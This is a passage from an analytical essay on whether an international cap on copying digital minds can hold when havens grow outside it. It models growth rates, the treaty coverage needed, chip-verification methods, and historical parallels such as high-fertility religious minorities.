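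Accelerating growth therefore protects a bloc whose cap only slightly slows its growth. In the earlier example, mindless software earned 90% as much as digital minds, the bloc's k was about 90% of the haven's, and a haven with 2% of compute took 128 years to reach half. With φ at 0.5, that haven would never reach half, because it would have to start with 45% of compute. A haven with a few per cent of compute has a chance of reaching half only if the cap greatly slows the bloc's growth or φ is small.

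These thresholds apply to compute. A haven that loses the race in compute eventually loses it in minds too, unless the cap fixes the number of minds in the bloc.

### Estimates of φ

The longest historical record suggests φ is above 0. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of the equation with random shocks and wear-out to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. The estimated exponent was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, a haven with ten times the k of the bloc it faces would need about 1.5% of the total.

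In Roodman's fitted model, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. An earlier use of the equation shows how unreliable such dates are. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of world population and got infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed decades before that date. Roodman takes his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something it depended on. Roodman also points out that standard growth models almost never produce steady exponential growth unless the modeller assumes it.

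Economists and forecasters dispute this reading of history. *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* mainly tests whether the growth rate has been proportional to output (φ = 1), and rejects the idea. Roodman replied in the comments that the important question is whether φ is above 0, since any positive value leads to infinity. The exact value matters a great deal for a haven, though. As φ drops from 1 to 0.55, the share it needs against a bloc with a tenth of its k falls from 9% to 1.5%. Roodman also accepts that growth may have sped up in separate bursts. If growth was exponential between bursts, as in a model of Hanson's, φ would usually be 0, and the danger to a cap would come from a haven that entered the next burst first.

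Evidence from industry suggests a wide range for φ. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) assumes that robots will build robots, and that their growth rate will double whenever the cost of making one halves. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it estimates that each halving will take one to five doublings in the number of robots, which implies a φ between 0.2 and 1. Computer chips have improved much faster. One estimate for Moore's law, the long-running rise in the number of transistors on a chip, has costs halving five times per doubling, which would make φ about 5. Forethought treats this as an outlier, but if compute kept following Moore's law, a haven would need 39% of the total even against a bloc with a tenth of its k.

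With fixed technology, φ is 0, and a head start of a given length gives a proportional advantage that stays constant over time. Binder notes that if an automated economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. If growth accelerates, the proportional advantage from a two-year lead keeps increasing.

### When size slows growth

Growth can also slow as a region gets bigger. For example, the haven's digital lawyers might all sell to the same few foreign customers, so each new copy would reduce what the others earn. In that case φ is below 0, and the ratio between the two sides approaches (k_h/k_c)^(−1/φ), whatever their starting shares.

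At φ = −1, suppose the haven starts with 2 units of compute and adds 10 a year, while the bloc starts with 98 and adds 1. The haven passes the bloc in the eleventh year, and its share climbs towards 10/11, or 91%. It would approach the same share even if it started with almost nothing. If both added equal amounts, each would approach half.

Biologists know this pattern from work on the origin of life. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* describes a model by Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith in which a population of self-copying molecules grows at a rate of kx^q, where q corresponds to 1 + φ. *The monetary growth order* (2012) sets out the consequences for competing types. When growth is slower than exponential, they coexist. When it is exponential, the fittest type takes over, even if it starts out rare. When it is faster, the most common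 type tends to win and then can't be displaced, which may be why all life uses nearly the same genetic code. Coexistence requires individuals to interfere with each other. In laboratory systems, according to *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, single strands of genetic material interfere by sticking together in pairs.

For any φ other than 0, the answer also depends on what counts as one region. If two exponential populations grow at the same rate, their total grows at that rate too, so borders don't matter. But with φ above 0, a bloc of 49 isolated countries, each with the same size and k as the haven, would grow no faster than the haven. The bloc benefits from its size only if its members trade and share technology.

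### A bloc that outgrows the rest

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world uses the growth equation with φ = 1. He argues that growth will accelerate once output can buy more labour, and that any initial lead will then widen. In his example, one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large.

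Because countries can trade with each other, a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter. If it refused to trade, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves, accelerate together and outgrow it, and its share would shrink towards zero. A country or bloc with more than half could stop trading and still outgrow the rest, so it could also insist on terms of trade that preserve its lead. The United States and its allies already have more than half between them. The United States might pass half alone if AI raised its output relative to everyone else's as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900.

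A covered bloc with most of the world's compute is like the larger trading bloc, and the haven is like the country left outside. If k were equal for both, a haven with 2% of the compute would have no chance. It can succeed only if the cap slows the bloc and the resulting advantage survives whatever the bloc does about trade.

No country can make everything it needs, however, so ending trade would reduce output. Forethought imagines that a break might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy then doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also avoid any fall in output by reducing trade gradually.

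A break would hurt a small haven more than the bloc, because the haven would lose nearly all its suppliers at once. Suppose the haven's k starts at ten times the bloc's, and isolation cuts it to a third of its starting value while leaving the bloc's unchanged. The share the haven needs would then rise from 9% to 23% at φ = 1, and from 1% to 8% at φ = 0.5.

Members of a bloc might hesitate to use their size this way. Forethought describes a hundred people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could reassure them, and a common commitment to the cap might serve as that ideology. But countries that joined to protect digital minds may not want to ruin a neighbour's economy.

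### Technology that crosses borders

Forethought's main reason for doubting that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest is that technology spreads. Copying helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. AI developers copy each other too. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that performance improved with more computing at the time of use, and even that graph made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Companies in a leading country would also compete to sell their products abroad, where buyers could take them apart. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

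Copying would help a small haven in the same way. Suppose technology spread instantly, so that each region's growth depended on the size of the world economy and its own k. The haven would then benefit from the bloc's size without losing its advantage in k, and the threshold would disappear. If the bloc's k were half the haven's, the haven would quadruple each time the bloc doubled. Starting from 2%, it would catch up once the bloc had grown 49-fold. If the bloc's k were a tenth of the haven's, the bloc would grow by only about half before the haven caught up. If it were 90%, the bloc would grow about 10^15-fold before that happened.

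So a bloc that relies on its size to keep the haven small has to stop its technology from reaching the haven. Controls on chip exports would only partly do this, because published research and AI models that anyone can download would still get through.

A long exchange below the LessWrong copy of the essay was also mainly about how fast technology spreads. Daniel Kokotajlo, the commenter who thought that even a small nation could win with a large enough head start, had already written *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). It uses historical analogies to argue that one AI project could gain a decisive lead even without a sudden jump in capability. A later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explains why this didn't happen in the Industrial Revolution. Spies had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it, whereas a single company could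 hoard its ideas through an AI transition lasting a few years. But a company that doesn't sell its inventions may lose out to one that does.

In the exchange on Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo argued that people leak and copy at human speed. If a country with superhuman AI progressed a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals would still need months or years to take apart each new product, which would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing. They then realised that Davidson had assumed both sides had capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed only one did. Davidson conceded that the rivals might be unable to overcome a six-month lead while AI was improving fastest, but said that once progress slowed, they would have AI about as good and would still have time to catch up if building up industry took many more years.

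Kokotajlo's example of a small leader was Israel, with 5% of the world's compute and a six-month lead over the United States, which had more than ten times as much compute. In the same comment, Kokotajlo withdrew the example because the United States "would actually catch up pretty fast with that compute advantage", but then assumed that catching up would take six months anyway. In that version, Israel would sell software and services to the world, spend the income on materials, and have advanced robot factories by the time the United States was converting its first plants.

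A haven for copying is less likely to have such a lead. It has looser rules than the bloc rather than better technology, and the bloc can put far more hardware into AI research. The haven would have its best chance if digital minds turned out to be much better researchers than any mindless software, because a cap on minds would then slow the bloc's research. A haven with a few per cent of compute might then get ahead, but it would still need chips, which the bloc could refuse to sell.

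### Ceilings on Earth

Growth can't keep accelerating, because machines take time and energy to make. *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from Binder's series, points out that an economy that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than the panels generate the energy used to make them, even if everything else were nearly free. φ would fall to 0 long before the equation reached infinity, then turn negative as land, energy and materials ran short.

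Mineral shortages are unlikely to limit growth soon. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that more expensive metal ores would lower an automated economy's maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Oil is scarcer, and building enough machinery for an economy four times today's size would use up most of it. Solar and nuclear power could replace oil, but growth would be slower.

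Energy sets a more distant limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth. That would take 17 years at one doubling a year, or nearly 400 years at 3% a year. A haven with only a slight advantage might still be small when growth reaches this limit. In the example with instantly shared technology and the bloc's k at 90% of the haven's, the haven's share of compute would rise from 2% to only 7% by the time the bloc had grown 100,000-fold.

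Once both sides have used all the space and energy available to them, their shares of compute depend on those limits and no longer on how fast they grew. Suppose compute ends up proportional to land, as it might if solar power supplied all the energy. A haven the size of Italy has about 0.2% of the world's land, so it would end up with about 0.2% of the compute. If it used 80% of that for digital minds, and the bloc's cap allowed 5% of the bloc's compute to be used for them, the haven would have about 3% of the world's digital minds. With a cap of 0.1%, it would have about 62%. A haven with nuclear power or imported electricity could have a larger share of compute than of land, although cooling would eventually limit it too.

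The order in which the two sides reach their limits also matters. A fast-growing haven could fill its territory while most of the bloc's was still empty, and hold a majority for some years before the bloc's larger capacity reduced its share. Forethought similarly argues that when a leading country's technology stops improving, other countries catch up, unless the leader has used its advantage to take something permanent.

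More efficient chips let more minds run within these limits. Forethought estimates that computation per unit of energy could improve about three-millionfold before conventional computing reaches a physical limit. If both sides had the same chips, their shares of compute would stay the same, but a fixed cap on the number of minds would have the same drawback for the bloc as it does when software becomes more efficient.

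### Resources nobody owns

A haven's territory limits its growth only until the haven expands beyond it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that growing populations of robots and digital minds would make unclaimed resources much more important, especially those in space, where nearly all of the solar system's resources lie. A society that could reach them might quickly become far larger than one that couldn't. They think rivals might be more inclined to try to outgrow each other until one had unbeatable military strength than to launch a costly attack immediately.

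Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a haven that captured a millionth of the Sun's energy would receive more than a thousand times as much as Earth does.

It is less clear that a small haven could reach space first. Forethought thinks countries might divide space roughly in proportion to their economies, in which case a country with 60% of world output would get about 60% of the new resources. Even then, a haven with 2% of output and 0.2% of the land would gain, because its ceiling would rise tenfold. A temporary lead could also become permanent if a country claimed its share while it was ahead.

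Forethought leaves open whether the first country to arrive could take far more than its share. A Forethought podcast lists reasons it might: good orbits are scarce, early arrivals get more chances to learn from mistakes, and equipment made in space doesn't have to be launched from Earth. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* questioned whether settling the solar system adds any first-mover advantage, arguing that an actor with more than half of all resources could pull ahead through accelerating growth anyway. A haven with 2% can't do that, so space would help it most if arriving early mattered more than being large.

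The haven would also need rockets, or someone willing to launch its hardware, and the bloc could refuse to do so. Once in orbit, a data centre registered in the haven would stay under the haven's law, because under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it. Bostrom and Shulman want new agreements to supplement the treaty, mainly to prevent conflict over resources and unsafe AI development in the rush to claim them. A bloc that wanted its cap to apply in orbit would have to add the cap to those agreements, preferably before anyone had built much there.

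## How much coverage a cap needs

How much leakage a cap can tolerate depends on its purpose and on how the haven grows. A government that only wants to keep its welfare budget solvent may not need a treaty. But if it wants most digital minds to live under decent laws, covering 98% of the world's compute may not be enough.

Bostrom's 2004 essay distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A population can lose what it already has, or it can keep all of it, and perhaps get richer, while becoming a shrinking fraction of a growing whole. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a prehistoric example of the first. Farming produced more food from the same land than foraging, so farming peoples grew more numerous and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. The foragers moved away, took up farming or died. Hanson expected the second for people who didn't want many copies of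 themselves. If they owned shares in the firms that lent money to uploads, they could stop working and still get steadily richer, but they would leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

Humans could live very comfortably on a tiny share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a future in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that can benefit from them far more. They think an ordinary person might find this over 90% as desirable as a future in which humans get everything, because digital minds would make the world so much wealthier. They think it is harder to stop one party from trampling the other afterwards. They warn that once one society has overwhelming military dominance, coercion may become easier and more attractive. A population that had lost only its share could then lose everything else too.

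### What each aim tolerates

Keeping welfare payments solvent and elections fair requires the least coverage. New copies can exhaust a basic income only if they can claim it, and can swing an election only if they can vote in it. Each country decides for itself who can do either. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, states are already more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. A country that treated the haven's copies as foreigners could protect its budget and its elections whatever share of the world's compute the haven had.

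Immigration wouldn't change this much. A mind can emigrate as a file, but once it arrives it has to run on the bloc's hardware, where it counts against the cap. Illegal copies made at home are a bigger threat. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state might give the products of illegal mass copying less political power than similar minds of other origins, so that nobody gains by making them. But this would penalize the copies for someone else's offence, and Bostrom and Shulman caution that people have used arguments for unequal treatment to justify oppression before.

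Wages are harder to protect, because the haven's lawyers don't need to immigrate to compete with the bloc's. Suppose the haven has 0.7% of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, uses 80% of them for minds, and runs one mind on each. It would have about 120,000 workers who never sleep. That is a tiny addition to the world's workforce, but it might be enough to take over one trade, such as contract law. Higher coverage would reduce the number of workers, but taxing the haven's services or refusing to buy them would protect wages at any level of coverage.

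Such a tax works only if the bloc can tell who did the work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system for AI agents that could help. Every copy would have to be registered when it was created, and the law could hold someone liable for whatever an unregistered copy did and require registered agents to report any unregistered ones they met. The paper concedes that people could still copy a freely available model onto hardware outside the system. The system would only reduce what such a copy could get from everyone inside it. Even a perfect system would do little for wages if mindless software could do the same jobs, since the cap doesn't restrict that software.

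Someone who wants to prevent suffering cares about the number of bad lives in the haven rather than the haven's share of all lives. In the earlier example, a haven with 2% of compute ran 16 minds and the bloc ran 49. Suppose half of the haven's minds have bad lives, compared with 2% of the bloc's. That makes about nine bad lives, eight of them in the haven. Without a cap there would be about 24, so the cap prevents about 15. Tightening it further, even to zero, would prevent only one more, while halving the haven's share of compute would prevent four.

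The coverage needed also rises as hardware accumulates. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year and the haven keeps its 2%, its eight bad lives become about 950 after five years. Holding the number at eight would require coverage to rise from 98% to 99.98% over the same period. Any limit on absolute numbers would likewise need more coverage as compute grows. Caviola and Saad mention one such limit that people might want for a different reason, to avoid creating a digital population with more moral weight than humanity.

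Not everyone who worries about suffering would want a tight cap. Shulman and Bostrom describe a family of views that recognize no general duty to create happy beings but a strong duty to avoid creating miserable ones. Some versions also require the future to contain at least as much good as bad, and these allow happy lives to offset miserable ones. In the example, a 5% cap prevents about 15 bad lives and more than 700 good ones, so someone who accepts offsetting might prefer the world without the cap.

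The remaining aim is to keep the haven from having most of the world's minds or most of its power. Under a 1% cap, a haven with 2% of compute has 62% of the minds. But if mindless software does most of the bloc's work, the bloc still has nearly all of the world's economic capacity, and the haven's majority of minds gives it little power.

Shulman (2010) warns in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that left emulations unregulated could soon become the strongest economically and militarily, and might spread its values by force. To do that, such a haven would need a large share of the world's output, which it would get only if the cap slowed the bloc's growth.

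Assadi's discussion suggests that even a small share of output can be dangerous and a large share can be harmless. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it much more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. If future technology strongly favours defence, though, a society could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Assadi counts this as one of three conditions that could free people from competitive pressure, along with a world government and strong coordination between states. With a strong enough defence, the bloc could shrink as a fraction of the world without losing anything it had.

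### Nine minds in ten

Suppose the members of the bloc want at least nine out of ten digital minds to live under their laws. With q for the largest share of minds that they will accept in the haven, the formula for the haven's share of minds turns into a limit on its share of compute:

s = q·u / (q·u + (1 − q)·h)

If the cap permits minds on 5% of the compute it covers, and the haven uses 80% of its compute for minds, the haven can have at most 0.005/(0.005 + 0.72), or 0.69%, of all compute. The cap must therefore cover at least 99.3%. If the cap permits 50%, the haven can have 6.5% of all compute and coverage can fall to 93.5%. The table shows how much hardware can remain outside the cap, based on the end-2025 stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, and how many minds exist in a world with room for 1,000.

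| Permitted fraction (u) | Coverage needed | H100-equivalents allowed outside the cap | Minds in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.86% | 31,000 | 11 |
| 5% | 99.3% | 150,000 | 55 |
| 20% | 97.3% | 590,000 | 216 |
| 50% | 93.5% | 1.4 million | 519 |
| 80% (no restraint) | 90% | 2.2 million | 800 |

At 5%, a single large company could use up the whole allowance. Megaspeed, for example, may have about 190,000 H100-equivalents in its Malaysian data centres. At 50%, the treaty could leave out all of Malaysia, which has at most 5% of the world's compute, but not China, which has about 10%.

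A looser cap might also be easier to get countries to adopt. Governments give up less by joining, owners have less reason to move their hardware abroad, and fewer people are tempted to cheat. So loosening the cap probably raises the coverage a bloc can get while lowering the coverage it needs. Assadi observes that it is much easier to imagine nearly all countries voluntarily joining a world government than all of them, and the same is presumably true of a treaty on copying. A bloc that wants most minds to live under good laws should therefore prefer a loose cap with broad membership to a strict one that a few countries reject. The looser cap works against the aim of a bloc that wants fewer minds to exist, because it allows nearly ten times as many.

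The haven's 80% matters as much as the bloc's 5%. If the haven used only 8% of its compute for minds, 93.5% coverage would be enough even under the 5% cap. Shiller thinks digital minds could number in the low billions by 2050 without hardware limiting them. Hardware that plentiful might keep the haven's share low, but it would also give a small haven room for everyone's minds. Suppose that people worldwide want enough minds to fill 0.1% of all compute, near the top of the range that Shiller thinks most likely, and that the bloc forbids nearly all of them. A haven with 0.69% of compute could run all the forbidden minds for foreign customers and still have most of its machines free. It wouldn't run out of room until coverage reached about 99.9%, so the bloc would do better to forbid its residents from renting there.

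### Coverage when the haven can grow

The calculations so far have held the haven's share of compute constant. The next table gives the coverage needed under each of the earlier growth models. It keeps the 5% cap and the haven's 80% use, and assumes that the cap remains a fixed percentage of the bloc's hardware.

| How the haven grows | What the treaty must cover | To keep the haven under half of all minds | To keep it under a tenth |
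|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, with a lasting advantage | Compute | 100% | 100% |
| Only by importing chips | New chips | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| By importing chips and making some, which doubles its odds | New chips | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Faster as it gets larger (φ = 0.55, bloc's k a tenth of the haven's) | Compute at the start | Just over 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Up to a fixed limit on land and energy | Land and energy | 94.1% | 99.3% |

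In the case in the first row, incomplete coverage only delays the cap's failure, so Hanson and Bostrom are right that a cap covering most of the world eventually fails.

The second and third rows depend on the supply leak rate m, which has to stay below 0.69% if the haven makes no chips, and below about 0.35% if domestic production doubles the haven's odds in compute. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a leak of roughly 3%, well above both limits. At that rate, a haven would end up with a third of the world's digital minds under a 5% cap. To keep nine minds in ten, the bloc would have to let at least 22% of its own compute run them.

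In the fourth row, the treaty needs near-complete coverage only for the first few years, provided the bloc's technology doesn't spread to the haven. The final row gives the shares once both sides have filled their territory and assumes that neither expands into space. If the bloc fixed the number of minds instead of a percentage of hardware, none of the figures below 100% would be safe while the haven's compute kept growing.

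### Shrinking the haven from outside

The first row of the table assumes that nobody interferes with the haven's growth. Suppose instead that outside action of some kind removes its compute at a continuous yearly rate d. The earlier equation for a haven that also attracts hardware from the bloc at the rate μ becomes

dR/dt = (Δg + μ − d)·R + μ

If d is no greater than Δg + μ, the haven's odds still rise without limit. If d is greater, the losses eventually balance the arrivals, and the odds settle at

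R = μ/(d − Δg − μ)

For example, if 0.5% of the bloc's compute moves to the haven each year and d exceeds the growth gap by 0.1, the odds settle at 0.005/0.095, or about 0.053, which means the haven holds 5% of world compute. So a treaty with incomplete coverage can survive a lasting exponential gap, as long as somebody keeps removing hardware faster than the haven gains on the bloc.

That takes a lot of removal if the gap is large. With Δg at 0.7, the example needs d = 0.8, so each year the haven loses 55% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Even 5% of compute is far too much for a bloc with a tight cap, because at the earlier 16-fold ratio it supports 46% of the world's digital minds. Reducing the haven's share to a tenth of all minds would require either d to exceed the gap by about 0.72 instead of 0.1, or annual relocation to fall from 0.5% to 0.07%. Reducing relocation looks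 much easier, since it happens on the bloc's own territory.

The haven's share stays steady only while the removal continues. If removal stopped when the haven had 5% of world compute, and the other rates stayed the same, the haven would have half about four years later. Even while its share is steady, the haven's population grows, because more hardware moves there as the bloc grows. The policy can therefore preserve the bloc's majority without reducing suffering.

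Removing compute also stops the minds that run on it. They could run again elsewhere if somebody keeps their files, but otherwise they die. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest saving the states of early AI systems that people restrict for safety, so that those systems can receive compensation once the danger has passed. A coalition formed to protect digital minds would have an especially strong reason to save the files of the haven's residents.

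### Secret copying inside the bloc

A country that signs the treaty may still contain people who break it. Hardware on which they copy freely has the same effect on the totals as hardware in the haven, so what counts is effective coverage:

effective coverage = legal coverage × share of violations stopped

Suppose the treaty covers 99.3% of compute, just enough for a 5% cap to keep nine in ten digital minds under the bloc's laws. If the bloc stops 95% of violations, effective coverage falls to 94.3%. If the owners of the other 5.7% use it as intensively as the haven does, they run almost half of the world's digital minds. Even if every country signed, the bloc would have to stop 99.3% of violations to meet its target.

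This is a worst case, because multiplying the two percentages assumes that every owner would break the cap if nobody stopped them. If only one owner in ten would, effective coverage is 98.8%, and uncontrolled hardware runs about 16% of all minds, which still misses the target but by much less. The number of owners who want to cheat matters as much as the number inspectors catch, which is another advantage of a cap that most owners accept.

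No government has tried to inspect for digital minds, but researchers have studied how inspectors might verify international limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into three parts. Inspectors must stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, and find existing chips that somebody has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two are technically feasible. Inspectors can watch a facility's power use and network traffic, check a sample of its declared work by rerunning it, and switch the facility off as a last resort. So few companies make advanced chips that a treaty organisation could track each chip from the factory.

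They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as sites get smaller. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At that size, 15 sites could hold the 150,000 H100-equivalents that a 5% cap can tolerate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that somebody could also install a few thousand AI chips in any of the roughly 500 existing data centres that use more than 10 megawatts. It therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves, from production through resale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects that records of who has held each chip, and rewards or protection for whistleblowers, would work even against small clusters.

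Public records are far too incomplete for this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to small companies and unknown owners, and somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions had no known owner. Even the low end of that range would be enough to defeat a 5% cap. But most of those owners have never had a reason to hide, and Epoch AI had to rely largely on public information. A government that could demand declarations and punish false ones should do much better.

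Growth in the world's compute would also help. If the bloc can stop new chips from disappearing, it only has to find those hidden when the treaty began. Suppose secret owners start with 5% of the world's compute and get no more. If production and wear-out dilute their share at the earlier rate of 0.8 a year, it falls below 0.7% in two and a half years. So if the cap rises with hardware, a bloc with good control over the factories could tolerate a bad initial search.

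### Governing every computer

A limit on AI training can exempt small computers, because training a powerful model takes thousands of chips, but running one mind might take a single chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that inspectors could locate the large ones within days or weeks. It also says that gathering chips into monitored facilities gets harder as the number people may keep elsewhere shrinks. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so at one chip per mind, a rich person could secretly run 16 digital people for that price.

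For a bloc that cares only about shares, those 16 minds are negligible. Hiding enough hardware to break the 99.3% target would cost nearly $5 billion at the same price, and purchases that large would be hard to conceal from whoever tracks the chips. But a state that wants to protect every digital mind can't ignore the 16, because they could be slaves. Bostrom and Shulman argue that protecting digital minds requires society to be able to govern whatever happens on "any hardware that is capable of housing such minds", including private computers. Otherwise an owner could torture or kill a mind without anyone noticing, and they think digital minds may need something like child protective services.

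Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary graphics cards and processors out of their analysis. If these chips could run digital minds, even the bloc that cares only about shares would have to monitor homes and offices, which together might hold far more than 0.7% of the world's usable compute.

Inspection on that scale would be very intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman's forgetful digital inspector might protect some privacy, especially if its code were public, as they suggest, so that anyone could check how it works. But they also say an AI might create other minds inside its own and mistreat them. Preventing this might require monitoring and restricting an AI's private thoughts by law. A digital citizen would then have less privacy than any human has ever had. Counting every mind accurately to enforce a cap would require the same access.

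Caviola and Saad's respondents mentioned that monitoring might itself limit digital populations if it became more expensive as they grew. Inspectors could also take up places under the cap. Shulman imagines a police force staffed by copies of a trusted emulation, with perhaps one officer for each resident who is not an officer. If those officers counted against the cap and worked all day, they would take half of the permitted places. Inspectors without minds would avoid this, but they would need to be able to recognise a mind.

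Shulman notes that such a force could enforce limits on copying or a liberal constitution, but could also impose an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He suggests that states that distrust each other could carry out inspections through joint teams with members from every state. The teams would regularly return to earlier saved versions of themselves, so they couldn't pass on what they had learned, and they could send only short, public messages. Any member could raise the alarm about a violation. These arrangements would protect each government's secrets from the others, but wouldn't protect residents if all the governments agreed to abuse the system.

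## What leaks did to other limits

Nobody has capped digital minds, so the whole model can't be tested against experience, but some of its parts resemble things that have been measured. A few religious minorities have grown faster than their neighbours for generations, shipowners have moved over two-fifths of the world's tonnage to the flags of three small countries, and factories kept using a gas that every government had agreed to give up. There are also technologies that almost every country restricts, although no treaty requires it.

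### Restraint that breeds itself out

The best-known precursor of the argument about copying concerns human families. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) credits it to the physicist Charles Galton Darwin. Suppose a government appeals to people to have fewer children. Some people respond more than others, and those who respond least have the most children. If children take after their parents, each generation contains a larger share of people who ignore such appeals. Darwin thought that *Homo progenitivus*, as he called this variety, could eventually replace *Homo contracipiens*, though this might take hundreds of generations. Hardin added that the inheritance need not be genetic, since parents can also pass on an attitude through upbringing.

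Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, worked out where such selection would end. In the equilibrium of their economic model, everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants given the available resources, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that these people save as if later generations counted as much as their own. Hanson cited the model in 1994, and his thrifty uploads closely resemble the people in it. But we can't tell from the equilibrium when a population would reach it. Collins notes that savings rates in Western countries are well below what the model implies, so either selection has a long way to go or something else is outweighing it.

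Hardin used the argument against appeals to conscience, and proposed instead coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to. A cap is coercion of that kind. Inside the bloc, someone who wants more copies than the law allows can't have them, and so can't pass that wish on to a larger share of the next generation. But restraint between governments is still voluntary, and Darwin's argument, applied to governments, is the same as Bostrom's.

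Hardin's own forecast now looks wrong. He thought no prosperous population had stopped growing for any length of time, and concluded that people would have to give up the freedom to breed. Since then, birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below replacement level, mostly without coercion.

### Minorities that outgrow their neighbours

High-fertility minorities test only the compounding part of the model, because they are not evading a limit. Their neighbours are also free to have large families. The table covers the Amish and the Hutterites, two Christian groups in North America, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, in Israel. The figures come from Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, and Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi)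 Society in Israel*. The growth rates for the Amish and Hutterites are calculated from the population counts. The Hutterite range is wide because the starting figure, for 2009, is an estimate based on the size of a typical colony.

| Group | Population | Recent growth per year | Doubling time | Births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 421,200 (2026) | About 3% | About 20 years | Five or more children per family |
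| Haredim in Israel | 1.45 million (2025) | 4.2% | 17 years | 7.5 per woman in 2003–2005, 6.5 in 2021–2023 |
| Hutterites | 58,392 (2024) | 0.4% to 1.4% | 50 to 190 years | Over 10 per woman until the mid-20th century, 4.8 by 1990 |

The Haredim provide the best check on the takeover formula, because Israel also counts the rest of its population. Their share of the population rose from 9.9% in 2009 to 14.3% in 2025, so their odds grew by about 2.6% a year. If that growth gap lasted, the formula would give them 24% in 2050 and half in about 2095. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics projects 24.4% for 2050 and the Israel Democracy Institute 22%, according to The Times of Israel's *'There is a need for a new, equitable social contract'*. So for a 25-year forecast, a formula with two inputs gives about the same result as a model that follows births and deaths by age.

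The forecasts have also held up reasonably well. An earlier one from the Israel Democracy Institute put the Haredi share at 14% in 2024, which was about right, but it predicted that births per woman would fall to 5.5 by the second half of the 2020s, and they have not fallen that far. Estimates of the birth rate and population vary. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports a rival estimate of 6.1 births per woman and only 1.26 million people in late 2024. A year's growth explains less than half of the difference between that count and Cahaner and Malach's. Since researchers disagree this much about people who live openly in a small, well-documented country, outsiders' counts of minds in a haven will be much less accurate.

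Israel's ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews gained political weight while still far from a majority. Cahaner and Malach report that the combined vote share of the two ultra-Orthodox parties rose from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. Malach, Yakir and Portal estimate in *Haredim in Israel 2050* (2026) that if Haredi patterns of schooling, work and military service stay as they are, Israel's output in 2050 will be about 10% lower than if they converge with those of other Jews. A government facing a fast-growing haven would likewise have reasons to act well before the haven had a majority by any measure.

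Even with steady growth, the Amish would take a long time to match the rest of the population of the United States and Canada. The two countries have roughly 380 million people, about 900 for every Amish person. If the Amish keep doubling every 20 years and everyone else's numbers stay flat, catching up would take 9.8 doublings, or nearly two centuries. In the year to June 2026, the Amish population grew by only 2.5%, and at that rate it would take about 275 years.

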